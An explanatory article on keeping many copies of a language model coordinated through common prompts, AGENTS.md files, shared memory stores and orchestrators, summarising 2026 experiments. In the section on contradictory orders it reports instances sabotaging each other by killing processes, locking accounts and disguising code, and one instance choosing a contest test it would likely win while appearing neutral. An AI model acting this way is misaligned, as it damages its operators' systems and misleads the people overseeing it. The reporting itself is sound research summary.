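# Shared memory, common prompts and orchestration as ways to keep many AI instances acting in concert

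## Why copies of one model need help to act together

Multi-agent coordination means getting several AI systems to work together on one job. Often the systems are all copies of a single large language model, a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. These groups have become large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 copies of Anthropic's model Claude that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI ran 10,000 copies of a model for 88 hours on one mathematics problem.

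Copies of one model tend to behave alike, but they still need managing. What a copy does depends on its input text as well as on the model, and no two copies have the same input for long.

### What an instance is

A model consists of its weights, a large set of numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. An instance is one running copy of the model with its own context. The context is all the text the instance can see at a given moment: its instructions, the messages it has received, the files it has opened and whatever it has written so far. Software measures this text in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about three quarters of an English word, but this is a rule of thumb because models divide text differently. A million tokens hold about 750,000 words for Anthropic's older models and about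 555,000 for its current ones.

The context window is the maximum length of a model's context. Anthropic likens it to a working memory, separate from the model's training data. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of a million tokens for all four of the company's latest models. That is the length of several long novels, which is a lot for one conversation but very little for a large project.

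A model's weights don't change while an instance works. When an instance opens a file, the contents go only into its own context, so a second instance on the next machine doesn't receive them. Even within a single conversation, the model doesn't retain anything between requests. Anthropic's programming interface is stateless, so the customer's software sends the entire conversation again with every request, and the model reads it from the top. (A beta feature stores the conversation on the company's side and deletes it five minutes after the last request.) For one instance to learn what another has found, a person or program normally has to add text about it to the first instance's context. Researchers have also tried passing internal numbers directly between instances.

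An instance that answers one question is not yet an agent. An agent is an instance that acts in a loop, using tools and reading the results. The model writes a request, say to run a program. Ordinary software runs the program and adds the output to the context, and the model reads it and chooses the next step. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write this loop in symbols, which in slightly simplified form are:

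- aₜ = π(hₜ): the agent's decision rule π picks an action a from its history h at step t
- oₜ = E(aₜ): the environment E returns an observation o
- hₜ₊₁ = hₜ with the pair (aₜ, oₜ) added at the end

Copies of one model with the same tools share the same π, and if they start from the same instructions, they also share the opening history h₀. Everything after that can differ. One different observation changes a copy's history and may lead it to a different action, which brings back another different observation. The environment also changes as the agents work, so the same action can return different results at different times. And because a model normally picks its words partly by chance, two copies with identical contexts can diverge at the first step.

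### Two copies after an hour

Suppose a shop tells each of two copies to cut the running time of the nightly sales report from forty minutes to under ten. Both can change the report's code and the database behind it.

Copy A looks at the database first. It finds a slow search on the column of customer numbers and speeds it up. It also renames the column from `cust` to `customer_id`, to match the rest of the database. Copy B starts with the code. It finds that the report fetches customers one at a time, thousands of times, and rewrites that part to fetch them all at once. B's new code uses the name `cust`, because that was the column's name when B looked. B also finds a note saying that the finance department's spreadsheet reads the finished report at six every morning and breaks if the layout changes.

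After an hour, A's context includes the new column name but nothing about the spreadsheet, while B's includes the spreadsheet but still has the old name. Neither copy has reasoned badly, and each would probably have acted much like the other if given the other's context. But B's code will fail when it runs against A's database, and A, not knowing about the spreadsheet, may well rearrange the report's layout next. The copies may also both have thought of storing the previous day's totals as a further saving, in which case the shop will pay for that work twice.

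An obvious remedy is to show every copy everything. That might work in a group of two, but large groups produce too much text. The first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a smaller team of agents finished in September 2026, took roughly 6 billion tokens of output. Martin's team of 1,000 used a third as many, but those 2 billion tokens would still fill about two thousand context windows. No member of the team could have read more than a small fraction of what the others wrote.

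Models also recall details less accurately as the number of tokens in their context grows, an effect that Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls context rot. This is partly because they relate every token to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. The decline is gradual, and milder in some models than in others, but it leads Anthropic to advise giving an agent the smallest set of useful tokens rather than showing it everything.

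Instances therefore pass each other only a selection or a summary. In Anthropic's systems, an agent sent to investigate something may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a report of 1,000 to 2,000. Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss of information a coordination tax. A single agent keeps one continuous record and can draw on all of it at each step, whereas a group has to compress its common knowledge into messages and loses some of it. In the shop, a summary of B's work could easily read "rewrote the customer query, report now faster" and leave out the spreadsheet.

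### The software around the agents

The harness is the ordinary software that starts agents, feeds them context and carries out their actions. In the 1,000-agent run that Martin describes, the harness gave each agent a sealed-off virtual computer and passed its requests through a gateway to a shared database and a shared store of files. It also sent the agent in charge 19 reminders of how much time remained. A harness is built on assumptions about what a model cannot do unaided, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that these become outdated as models improve. The same warning applies to much of the research on coordination, since a result from early 2026 about what agents cannot do by themselves may not hold for later models.

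Many groups consist of an orchestrator, an agent that divides a goal into tasks, assigns them and gathers the results, and workers, agents that each carry out one assigned task. The Fermat team had one orchestrator and 999 workers. This arrangement does not by itself give workers access to the orchestrator's context. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a worker in an agent team loads the project's standing instructions and receives a starting message from the orchestrator, but Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* notes that the orchestrator's conversation history does not carry over. If the user spent half an hour explaining to the orchestrator why one approach was out of the question, the worker receives that information only if the orchestrator wrote it down.

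Much of the evidence on large groups comes from programming, where agents have adopted the tools that human programmers use to avoid interfering with each other's work. A repository contains a project's files and the record of changes to them, and a commit is one saved set of changes. Programmers and agents usually work on a branch, a separate line of commits that does not change the main version. A pull request is a proposal to merge a branch into the main version, which lets others check it first. A merge conflict occurs when two changes edit the same text and the software cannot combine them automatically.

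Merge conflicts are a nuisance, but they are visible. The clash in the shop would not produce one, because A's change to the database and B's change to the code affect different text. The software would combine them without a warning, and the report would fail that night.

### Same facts, same plan, same aim

"Acting in concert" can mean that many copies have the same facts, follow the same plan, or pursue the same aim. A group can have any one of these without the others.

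The shop's copies did not share the same facts. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) isolates that problem in an experiment. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts that all four agents had favoured the worse option, but individual agents held further facts that together showed the other was better. Groups running Mythos 5, the strongest model in the comparison, gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could reason from them. The groups failed because agents did not convey the facts they held with enough weight to change the others' votes, even though free discussion among four agents is about as easy as communication gets.

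A common plan specifies who does what, and in what order. Agents can agree on every fact about a project and still all start on the same task. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent twelve hours building a computer game. In the largest groups, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests and got few of them merged. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, got most of theirs merged, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Keeping to separate files is a plan of a sort, but a thin one, because the agents avoid conflicts by not collaborating. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files heavily and merged most of their work. The games were bad in every case, so a high merge rate is weak evidence that a group had a good plan, or even a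 coherent one.

The same training may give copies of one model similar general dispositions, but each copy gets the aim of a particular job from its context. Anthropic put three instances of one model to work on the same piece of software and told each to translate it into a different programming language, without mentioning the other instances. Instances of every model tested got into what the company calls a turf war. They killed each other's programs, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own code as a rival's. Across 120 runs per model, most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

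In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents reached a truce by holding a speed contest between the languages. The losers gave way to the winner, so two of the three abandoned what they had been told to do. The setup was also extreme, since the agents had orders they could not reconcile and enough control over the machine to do real damage. It still shows that identical weights do not guarantee a common aim.

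Facts and aims also affect each other. Many of the turf wars that ended well did so once the agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. A line in the opening instructions could have supplied that fact. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in milder conditions. In all four of its simulated settings, which included a shared budget and a group food order, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. The remedy depended on the setting. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped with the budget, where the agents needed an agreed way to decide. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with the food order, where they needed to know what had already happened.

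Each mechanism in the following sections, including shared files, task lists and orchestrators, has to keep the copies in agreement on facts, plan and aim. A shared file of notes, for instance, could spread the new column name without stopping two agents from building the same thing.

Some writers expect that enough of these mechanisms together would let a great many copies work as one organization, without the internal friction of human ones, because copies start out with the same abilities and dispositions. An agent can also be duplicated along with everything in its context, which no employer can do with an experienced member of staff. But Anthropic points out that human organizations can spare the time for long meetings before work begins, whereas agents use about as many resources passing on context as acting on it.

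## Common instructions given to every instance

The simplest way to coordinate copies is to start them all with the same text. The harness does this by placing a set of instructions, called a common prompt, in the context of every instance in a group. In the shop, two sentences would have been enough, one telling every instance to leave the column names alone and the other telling it not to change the report's layout, because finance reads it at six. But somebody has to know these things before the work starts, and a common prompt is only one of several sets of instructions that an instance receives.

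### Four layers and their authors

The deepest layer of instruction is in the model's weights rather than in the context. Developers train a model to have certain values and habits, so every copy has them. OpenAI (2025) describes the behaviour it wants in a public document, the Model Spec. Its models should obey the developers who build on them and the people who use them, except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. OpenAI concedes that its overarching goals are too broad to dictate what to do in a complex case, which is why the other layers exist.

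The operator, the company or person that sets up the agent, writes the system prompt. It comes at the start of the context and gives the agent its role and general rules. Ready-made coding tools also include a lot of text from their makers. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, intercepted the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. Their test user typed 21 characters. In the latest releases, the whole request was 29,000 to 125,000 characters long, so the user's words made up less than 0.1% of it. A real task would be longer, but the maker's text would still make up most of the first request. In Claude Code, 77% of the request was tool descriptions, some of which also include instructions on when to use the tool.

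These instructions change without the user doing anything. About 29% of the updates that Paixão and colleagues examined altered the instructions or the tools. Claude Code's rule about comments in code changed five times. For a long stretch it banned unrequested comments, and it now requires the model to match the density of existing comments. Two copies of one model can therefore start from different instructions because one machine has an older release of the tool.

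The people who run a software project write the next layer, an instruction file kept in the repository. It is usually called AGENTS.md, though Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md. The file typically covers how to build and test the program and which conventions to follow, and the harness loads it into every session. For many projects this is the nearest thing to a common prompt. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one of the two files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories. Of the 2,388 repositories that had both, most used one file only to point to the other, but 598 kept separate content in each, so agents running on different tools would follow different instructions there.

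The task itself comes last. A user writes it or, in a group, an orchestrator often does. Two workers' instructions usually differ most in this part.

### When the layers conflict

OpenAI assigns every instruction an authority level, and when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from a larger set of defaults, which they can. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version put the platform's rules first, then the developer's, then the user's, then general guidelines. When two instructions at the same level conflicted, an explicit instruction took precedence over an implicit one. If that did not settle the conflict, the later instruction took precedence.

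Under the AGENTS.md specification, quoted in Augment Code's *AGENTS.md vs CLAUDE.md*, the project file closest to the code being edited takes precedence, and whatever the user types in the chat overrides every file. A project can therefore deliberately give different instructions to agents in different folders. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, applies this idea by reading the user's personal file first, then the project's files from the top folder down to the one it is working in.

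Models follow these orders of priority only loosely. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) put contradictory rules in different parts of the instructions and recorded which rule the agent obeyed, in 916 runs with nine models. System prompts, project files and user requests tied exactly for first place. Tool descriptions came fourth, and descriptions of skills, which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of work, came last. The tie doesn't fit well with a rule that the user overrides everything, or with one that the developer outranks the user. The test used only four pairs of contradictory rules and older models, and only six of the nine models showed the full order individually. Still, someone who leaves a contradiction between two layers can't be sure which rule an agent will follow, or that every copy in a mixed group will follow the same one.

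### What a common prompt can settle

A common prompt can state the aim, set conventions and assign roles. The most detailed account of doing this at scale comes from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Its system ran for a week, with hundreds of agents at a time building a web browser. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin writes that the extra agents and time amplified everything, including unclear instructions.

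The opening instructions told the agents to implement the web's technical specifications. This was too vague, and agents went deep into features that few websites use instead of working on the important ones first. The instructions also didn't say that the browser should be reasonably fast, and the agents ignored speed until they were given explicit instructions and enforced time limits. Although told to build the browser from scratch, they used outside libraries until the instructions for a later run named the ones they must not use. The first version's architecture could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the specification given to the agents. Hundreds of agents had followed it faithfully, so a gap in the text became a flaw in the whole program.

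Some changes of wording had large effects:

- Constraints worked better than reminders. "No TODOs, no partial implementations" got better results than telling agents to remember to finish their work.
- Numbers worked better than adjectives. Told to "generate many tasks", a planner produced a few, whereas "20-100 tasks" led it to plan on a much larger scale.
- A checklist had a side effect, because agents concentrated on the listed items and neglected the rest.

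Lin also advises leaving out information the model already has and explaining only what is specific to the project or to working in a group.

These are an engineer's observations from one project, and Cursor changed its models and its harness along the way. Measurements only weakly support the advice about constraints. In the main part of Huang and colleagues' study, 12 models failed 23.8% of the time on rules that demanded an action or set a minimum, and 20.8% of the time on rules that forbade something or set a maximum. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin argues more broadly that the harness and the model matter but "the prompts matter more". That may be true of a project where the engineers had already settled on strong models, but nobody has tested it as a general claim.

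Roles are harder to assign with a common prompt, because identical text cannot by itself give each copy a different role. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time in an early version of its game-building experiment, 18 of them created a branch with the same name. Each copy needs something of its own in its context, such as a number, a job title or a separate task. Even that may not be enough, because prompts that prescribed types of team or named one agent CEO made little difference in the same line of experiments.

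### Whether agents obey their project files

Common instructions coordinate a group of agents only if the agents follow them. For *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected instruction files from 268 repositories, along with commits that agents had made while those files were in force. A model then wrote small programs to test whether a commit complied with a given instruction. Across the 2,053 instructions they could check this way, the average compliance rate was 59.8%.

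The average obscures a sharp split, with agents following 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none and only 8.3% in some. Part of this split is an artefact, since half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, but it persisted when the researchers required at least five. The programs that checked compliance were also unreliable, and in a manual sample only 71% tested what they were supposed to. If the split is real, its implications for coordination are mixed. Copies that all ignore the same rule at least behave alike, but the rule can't stop them from interfering with each other's work. Among the categories with enough instructions to judge, compliance was lowest, at 34%, for workflow rules, such as how to name branches and format commits. Groups depend heavily on these rules, though the gap between this category and the others was no longer statistically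 significant once the researchers excluded instructions that had been tested only a few times.

An agent may appear to obey a rule when it would have done the same thing without it. Huang and colleagues corrected for this by also running tasks with the rule withheld. Their 12 models complied with between 72% and 86% of all rules, but every model did worse, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points, on rules that went against its habits. A model made most of the judgements about compliance, and a different model often disagreed with it, so the absolute figures are shaky. The lower compliance with rules that go against a model's habits is plausible, however, and it matters because there is little use in a rule the model would follow anyway.

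Software outside the model can enforce some rules. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a system called ContextCov, which turns the rules in an AGENTS.md file into automatic checks. Compliance reached 88.3%, compared with 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. Most instances may never read shared instructions that the harness doesn't load automatically. The paper also cites a study in which agents, unless reminded, opened a project's policy on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs.

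### Whether the files improve the work

Controlled studies from 2026 disagree about cost and find little effect on correctness. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent tried each task with no file, with the developers' file and with a model-generated file. The researchers also compared no file with a generated one on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard set of real programming problems. Compared with no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average and generated files lowered it by 0.5 to 2 points, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Generated files also raised the cost by 20% to 23%.

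The files did affect the agents' behavior. Agents used a tool called `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which accounts for the cost. Most files included an overview of the project, but agents with an overview took about as long to find the relevant code as agents without one.

By contrast, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), by Lulla and colleagues, reports that an agent worked faster and wrote fewer tokens with the file. According to Osmani's *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, the agent carried out 124 real pull requests with and without the file, with everything else unchanged. With the file, the median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output tokens fell by 17%.

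In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tried to reconcile the two results. He ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, three times each under three conditions, for 288 usable runs. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without any project guidance, 55.6% with the AGENTS.md text always in its context, and 55.6% when it could look things up in a set of project notes. Codex passed 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9% under the same conditions. None of these differences is distinguishable from chance, and the study was small enough that it could easily have missed a large effect. When Khatri examined the near misses, he found that the agents had lacked skill rather than information. For example, one had built an entire optimization but introduced a bug that no instruction file would have prevented.

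One project's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, and this appeared to make Claude Code run them less often. It ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt with the warning, compared with 3.67 without it. Such a warning may save time only on projects with slow tests, which could explain part of the disagreement over cost.

Adding more text to the instructions does not reliably improve results. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had two models rebuild five small Python libraries from an instruction file alone, using all 31 combinations of five kinds of content. Including all five kinds did not reliably produce better code.

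Each of these experiments measured one agent on one task. The main reason to give a group of agents the same instruction file is to make their code fit together better, and none of the experiments tested this by comparing ten agents with a shared file to ten without it. The results are therefore good grounds for keeping instruction files short, but they provide little evidence about the files' value for coordination.

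### Facts that arrive after the start

A common prompt is fixed when somebody writes it. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex assembles its instructions once per run, so the prompt of an agent that started at eleven won't include a correction made at noon. In the shop, copy B could not have learned from a prompt written in the morning that copy A was about to rename a column. A prompt can include an instruction to announce such changes, but agents need another channel to send the announcements.

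An outdated prompt can be worse than none. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. For instance, the file might call for reporting progress with Python's `print` command when the whole program had moved to a logging system. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project, and followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the contradiction in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests failed in 17 of those.

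Xu and Wu trace this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness presents the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that a malicious web page can't give an agent orders. The same training leads a model to rank a fresh observation below an old instruction. In a group, this affects every instance at once, because each new one loads the same outdated line.

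Adding one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, directing agents to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report the disagreement, raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. All tests passed. A common prompt can specify which source to believe when new facts turn up, even though it cannot contain those facts in advance. The experiment covered only cases in which the documentation was outdated. If the code were wrong and the documentation right, the same instruction would presumably spread the error.

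### Contradictory orders

In Anthropic's turf-war experiment, three instances shared everything except their task: each was told to translate the same program into a different language. The experiment was a simplified version of similar behaviour the company had seen in real use. Each instance ran in Claude Code on its own virtual machine, and the Python program was on a fourth. Each model had 120 runs of four hours each.

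With every model, the instances soon assumed that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose, and their sabotage became more aggressive. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. A run ended by force if one instance shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if they all agreed on a settlement. The fourth kind covered runs that never settled.

Runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 usually resulted in force or stalemate, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, and Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. In many of the successful runs, the instances left written apologies, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in.

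Instances with the same weights still need shared instructions. One difference in their tasks was enough to set the copies against each other. Their similarity may have made the conflict worse, since each was disposed to read the others' actions as hostile and to retaliate.

Newer models nearly always make peace, so a group of Mythos 5 instances is clearly safer to give a faulty prompt than a group of Sonnet 4.6 instances. But the improvement does not simply follow from greater capability. Anthropic found that the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before negotiating, so a stronger model can also do damage faster. Even after a truce, the instances still don't know which language the owner wanted. Some Mythos 5 groups chose a language by speed contest, and in one of these contests the instance working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win.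 The owner could have settled the matter by naming one language in all three prompts.

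## Shared memory stores

A shared memory store is a set of files, a database or a wiki that many instances read and write. Instances can use it to record facts they learn after work has begun, too late for any common prompt, as when Copy B in the shop learned about the finance department's spreadsheet. Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) describes an early design, MemGPT (2023), which had a memory hierarchy modelled on a computer's operating system. MemGPT agents chose what to keep in context and what to move to outside storage. A group of agents can share that outside storage.

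### How a fact gets from one copy to another

Copy B has to decide that the spreadsheet is worth recording and write an entry. The store has to index the entry so that others can find it. Copy A has to make a query that retrieves it, and the harness has to insert the result into A's context before A rearranges the report. The fact can get lost at any of these steps.

A loss is hardest to notice when no agent writes the entry in the first place. B isn't working on the layout, so it may regard the spreadsheet as a detail and not record it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 pairs of contradictory figures in the documents for 11 legal review tasks. They compared a single agent with a group whose lead wrote the report from what its workers passed on. Together, the workers read both figures in 68.7% of the pairs, compared with 50.2% for the single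 agent, but they reported both for only 35.2% of the pairs they had read. The group flagged 13.2% of the conflicts, and the single agent flagged 16.2%.

The group did better than the single agent when one worker had read both figures (34.2% against 22.5% on the same cases), and worse when different workers had read them (10.0% against 18.9%). A worker that has seen only one figure can't tell that it contradicts another, so it has little reason to mention it. These workers were sending messages to a lead, but an agent writing to a shared store also has to decide what to include without knowing what the other agents have read. The single agent also missed most of the conflicts it had read, so handoffs weren't the only problem.

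B may also describe the fact badly. An instance that hadn't seen the note would understand little from "Don't move the columns." Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, reduces this risk by giving entries a fixed form. According to GitHub (2026), an agent records a memory by calling a tool with a subject, a fact, citations to particular lines of code and a reason. In GitHub's example, the fact is that a version number must match in three files, the citations give the three lines, and the reason is that a mismatch can cause subtle bugs.

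Wording also affects whether the store can find the entry. Many stores use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The store converts each query in the same way and returns the entries with the closest lists. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 real facts that had changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. When every statement gave the person's full name, a standard search ranked the current fact first for 46.4% of queries. When later statements used a short form, such as a surname, the figure fell to 11.1%.

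Even a well-indexed entry is useless until an instance retrieves it, and A has no reason to search for a spreadsheet it doesn't know exists. Copilot avoids this problem by inserting a repository's most recent memories into the prompt of each new session. In a busy repository, though, newer memories may push an old but important one off the list.

The search may also return an outdated fact. Suppose one entry in the shop's store lists the customer column as `cust`, and a later entry lists it as `customer_id`. A query about the column's name matches both about equally well. In Murshed's test with full names, the search put an outdated version first 53.0% of the time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, cites a lower range of 15% to 40% for standard retrieval over changing knowledge. Murshed's figure is probably higher because every fact in the test had changed at least once.

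Sorting the top two results by date put the current fact first 92.5% of the time, but the old version was still returned with it. Murshed compared two stores that returned the same top result for every query and differed only in the other text they returned. When the entries showed no dates, models reading from the store that also returned old versions were less accurate, by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for another. So A can have the right entry in its context and still answer incorrectly because of the outdated entries around it.

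### Files, databases and wikis

The simplest store is a folder of text files. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line program over nearly 2,000 sessions. Each session started with an empty context, so Carlini told the agents to keep extensive progress files and update them often. When stuck on a bug, an agent would often keep a running list of failed approaches, which could save its successor from trying them again. The agents could communicate only through the shared repository.

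Files need no special software, and agents already know how to read and edit them, but folders get untidy. *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) found that organizing a folder well roughly halved the effort of finding things in large collections but didn't improve any agent's answers. As the folders grew, only the strongest managing agent kept them organized. Accumulated memories still helped every model tested, so agents are better off with an untidy folder than with no folder.

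Vector search, the method based on embeddings, suits collections too large to browse. It stores text in fragments and needs no agreed categories, but Murshed's results show that similarity is a poor guide to which of two versions is currently true.

A structured database keeps each fact as a separate record. When a new version arrives, the database can overwrite the old one, or mark it invalid but keep it so that a mistaken replacement can be undone. Either way, the software must first identify that two statements describe the same fact. In Murshed's test, a database that matched exact names and overwrote old versions ranked the current fact first 97.2% of the time when statements used full names, but 16.9% when later ones used short forms. Matching approximate names raised the short-form result to 71.4%. Applying the same matcher to the query as well, and sorting its matches by date, raised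 it to 83.1%.

Murshed found that Graphiti, a database of this kind, correctly marked old facts as invalid when new ones arrived, but its default search ignored the marks. *MoM* (2026) points out that such databases settle conflicts by date, so they can't record an unresolved disagreement between two sources. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) proposes keeping each memory's original text beside an updated version. It also proposes separating team records, such as decisions and instructions, from individual ones, such as failed attempts.

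In a wiki, agents do more work when writing so that readers have less to do. Karpathy (2026), in *LLM Wiki*, describes a personal wiki in which an agent writes and maintains all the pages about a set of original sources, which it never alters. It may revise 10 to 15 pages for one new source. An index gives a one-line summary of every page, a dated log records each change, and the agent periodically checks the whole wiki for contradictions and superseded claims. Karpathy finds that the index is enough for about 100 sources and hundreds of pages, after which a search engine becomes useful. His account is based on one user's experience and includes no measurements.

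The database company Chroma has built Foundation, a wiki for groups of agents. Each agent takes a batch of new material, searches for relevant pages, reads them and updates those that need it. Escriva, in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, argues that plain files without a search index would use far too many tokens at this scale. Simultaneous edits were the harder problem, and Chroma had to design its own locking system to handle them.

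### Measured gains from sharing

The largest test of shared memory in the 2026 literature, *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026), covers 34 different models. The researchers stored records of successful attempts at household chores in a text-based game called ALFWorld and errands on simulated websites in WebArena. They cut each record into overlapping pieces. Each piece contained five steps and was indexed by the task, the five steps before them and what the agent could see at that point. An agent could therefore look up what others had done next in a similar situation.

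In ALFWorld, the average success rate rose from 47% without the store to 55% with it. It reached 64% when a second program, trained on which past retrievals had helped, chose among the top 20 results. Agents also benefited from records left by weaker models, and the store became more useful as it grew. In WebArena, the success rate rose only from 18% to 20%, or about two more of the 88 test tasks, and the second program added no improvement. The agents worked on separate tasks, so the experiment shows that instances can reuse each other's experience but doesn't test whether a store keeps a joint project consistent.

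Copies of one model may find it slightly easier to share memories than different models do. *MemCollab* (2026) argues that memories distilled from one model's work carry that model's reasoning style and biases, which makes them harder for other models to use. Identical copies avoid this mismatch, though they would also share the biases. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that sharing helped most when an agent had little relevant experience of its own, as is the case for a newly started copy.

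Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *CoMemBench*, studied something closer to a joint project. They built 800 workflows in which several workers depended on each other's results, and compared ways of sharing memory in addition to the handoffs that each workflow required. To test whether workers could ignore information that didn't apply to them, they added one unsuitable record, such as a superseded result or one meant for another worker, and checked whether the worker still completed a step it had managed without that record. The table gives some of the results, in percent, for tasks that used software tools and for changes to code. Mem0, A-Mem and PlugMem are ready-made memory systems.

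| Extra shared memory | Tool tasks: steps completed | Tool tasks: unsuitable record resisted | Code: whole workflows completed | Code: unsuitable record resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 97.1 | 0.0 | 89.4 |
| Everything | 86.9 | 72.4 | 16.0 | 71.9 |
| Vector search | 86.9 | 70.6 | 18.0 | 73.9 |
| Mem0 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 2.0 | 89.1 |
| A-Mem | 85.8 | 87.9 | 18.4 | 63.9 |
| PlugMem | 83.1 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 91.3 |

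More sharing generally helped the workers make more progress but also made them easier to mislead, and no system was best at everything. In document-search tasks, however, workers that saw everything resisted unsuitable records better than those with no extra memory. Sharing everything used 672,000 tokens per task, compared with 489,000 for no extra sharing. All the workers ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and stronger models might be harder to mislead.

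The best evidence from everyday use comes from GitHub's comparison of Copilot agents with and without shared memories. Developers merged 90% of the pull requests from coding agents with memories and 83% of those from agents without them. For the code-review agent, the share of positive feedback was 77% with memories and 75% without. Both differences were highly statistically significant. Developers' acceptance is a reasonable but indirect measure of quality. Most of the benefit probably passed from earlier sessions to later ones rather than between agents working at the same time.

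### Cursor's Field Guide

The Field Guide is a small store that Cursor added to the harness behind its large programming runs. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes it as a folder owned entirely by the agents. The harness inserts the folder's index file into every agent's context at the start. The agents choose what to include, subject only to a line limit.

Automatic insertion means that no agent has to think to search the index, but every agent has to read every line of it. With hundreds of agents, a single wordy entry wastes a lot of tokens. The budget limits this waste and forces some pruning, because once the index is full, an agent can add an entry only by shortening or deleting something else.

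Lin favors recording only surprises because a model's weights are frozen, so a bug that catches one agent will probably catch the next copy too unless its context includes a warning. Recording what every copy would already expect adds nothing. In the shop, the spreadsheet that breaks when the layout changes would deserve an entry, but the fact that the report uses a database would not.

Surprise is a less useful test for decisions. If two names for a column are equally sensible, neither will surprise anyone, but the group still has to pick one. Cursor's agents record such choices separately, in shared design documents. Code that depends on a decision includes a reference to its document, and the compiler, which turns code into runnable software, checks that reference. When two planners have contradicted each other, another agent merges their documents, and the resolution reaches the dependent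 code through the references.

Lin calls the Field Guide an early experiment with promising results, but gives no figures for the guide alone. Cursor tested its whole new harness against the old one by having each rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual. After four hours, the new harness had passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models used, and the old one had passed 11% to 77%. But the new harness also had its own version control system, an agent that resolved merge conflicts, stricter rules for planners and several layers of review, and Lin suspects that the reviews did much to sustain quality. Cursor reports no run that left out only the guide, so the guide's contribution to the improvement is unknown. Lin also does not say how often agents acted on an entry, how many entries were wrong or whether a different line budget would have worked better.

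### Who may write, and what gets deleted

Any of Cursor's agents may edit the Field Guide, but a Copilot agent can store a fact about a repository only while working for someone with permission to change that repository, according to GitHub's documentation. The fact then becomes available to everyone who uses Copilot's memory there, and the repository's owner can review and delete it. These permissions matter more now that the feature is on by default for individual subscribers, a change GitHub announced in March in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). They keep outsiders from writing to the memory but don't prevent an authorized agent from storing something false.

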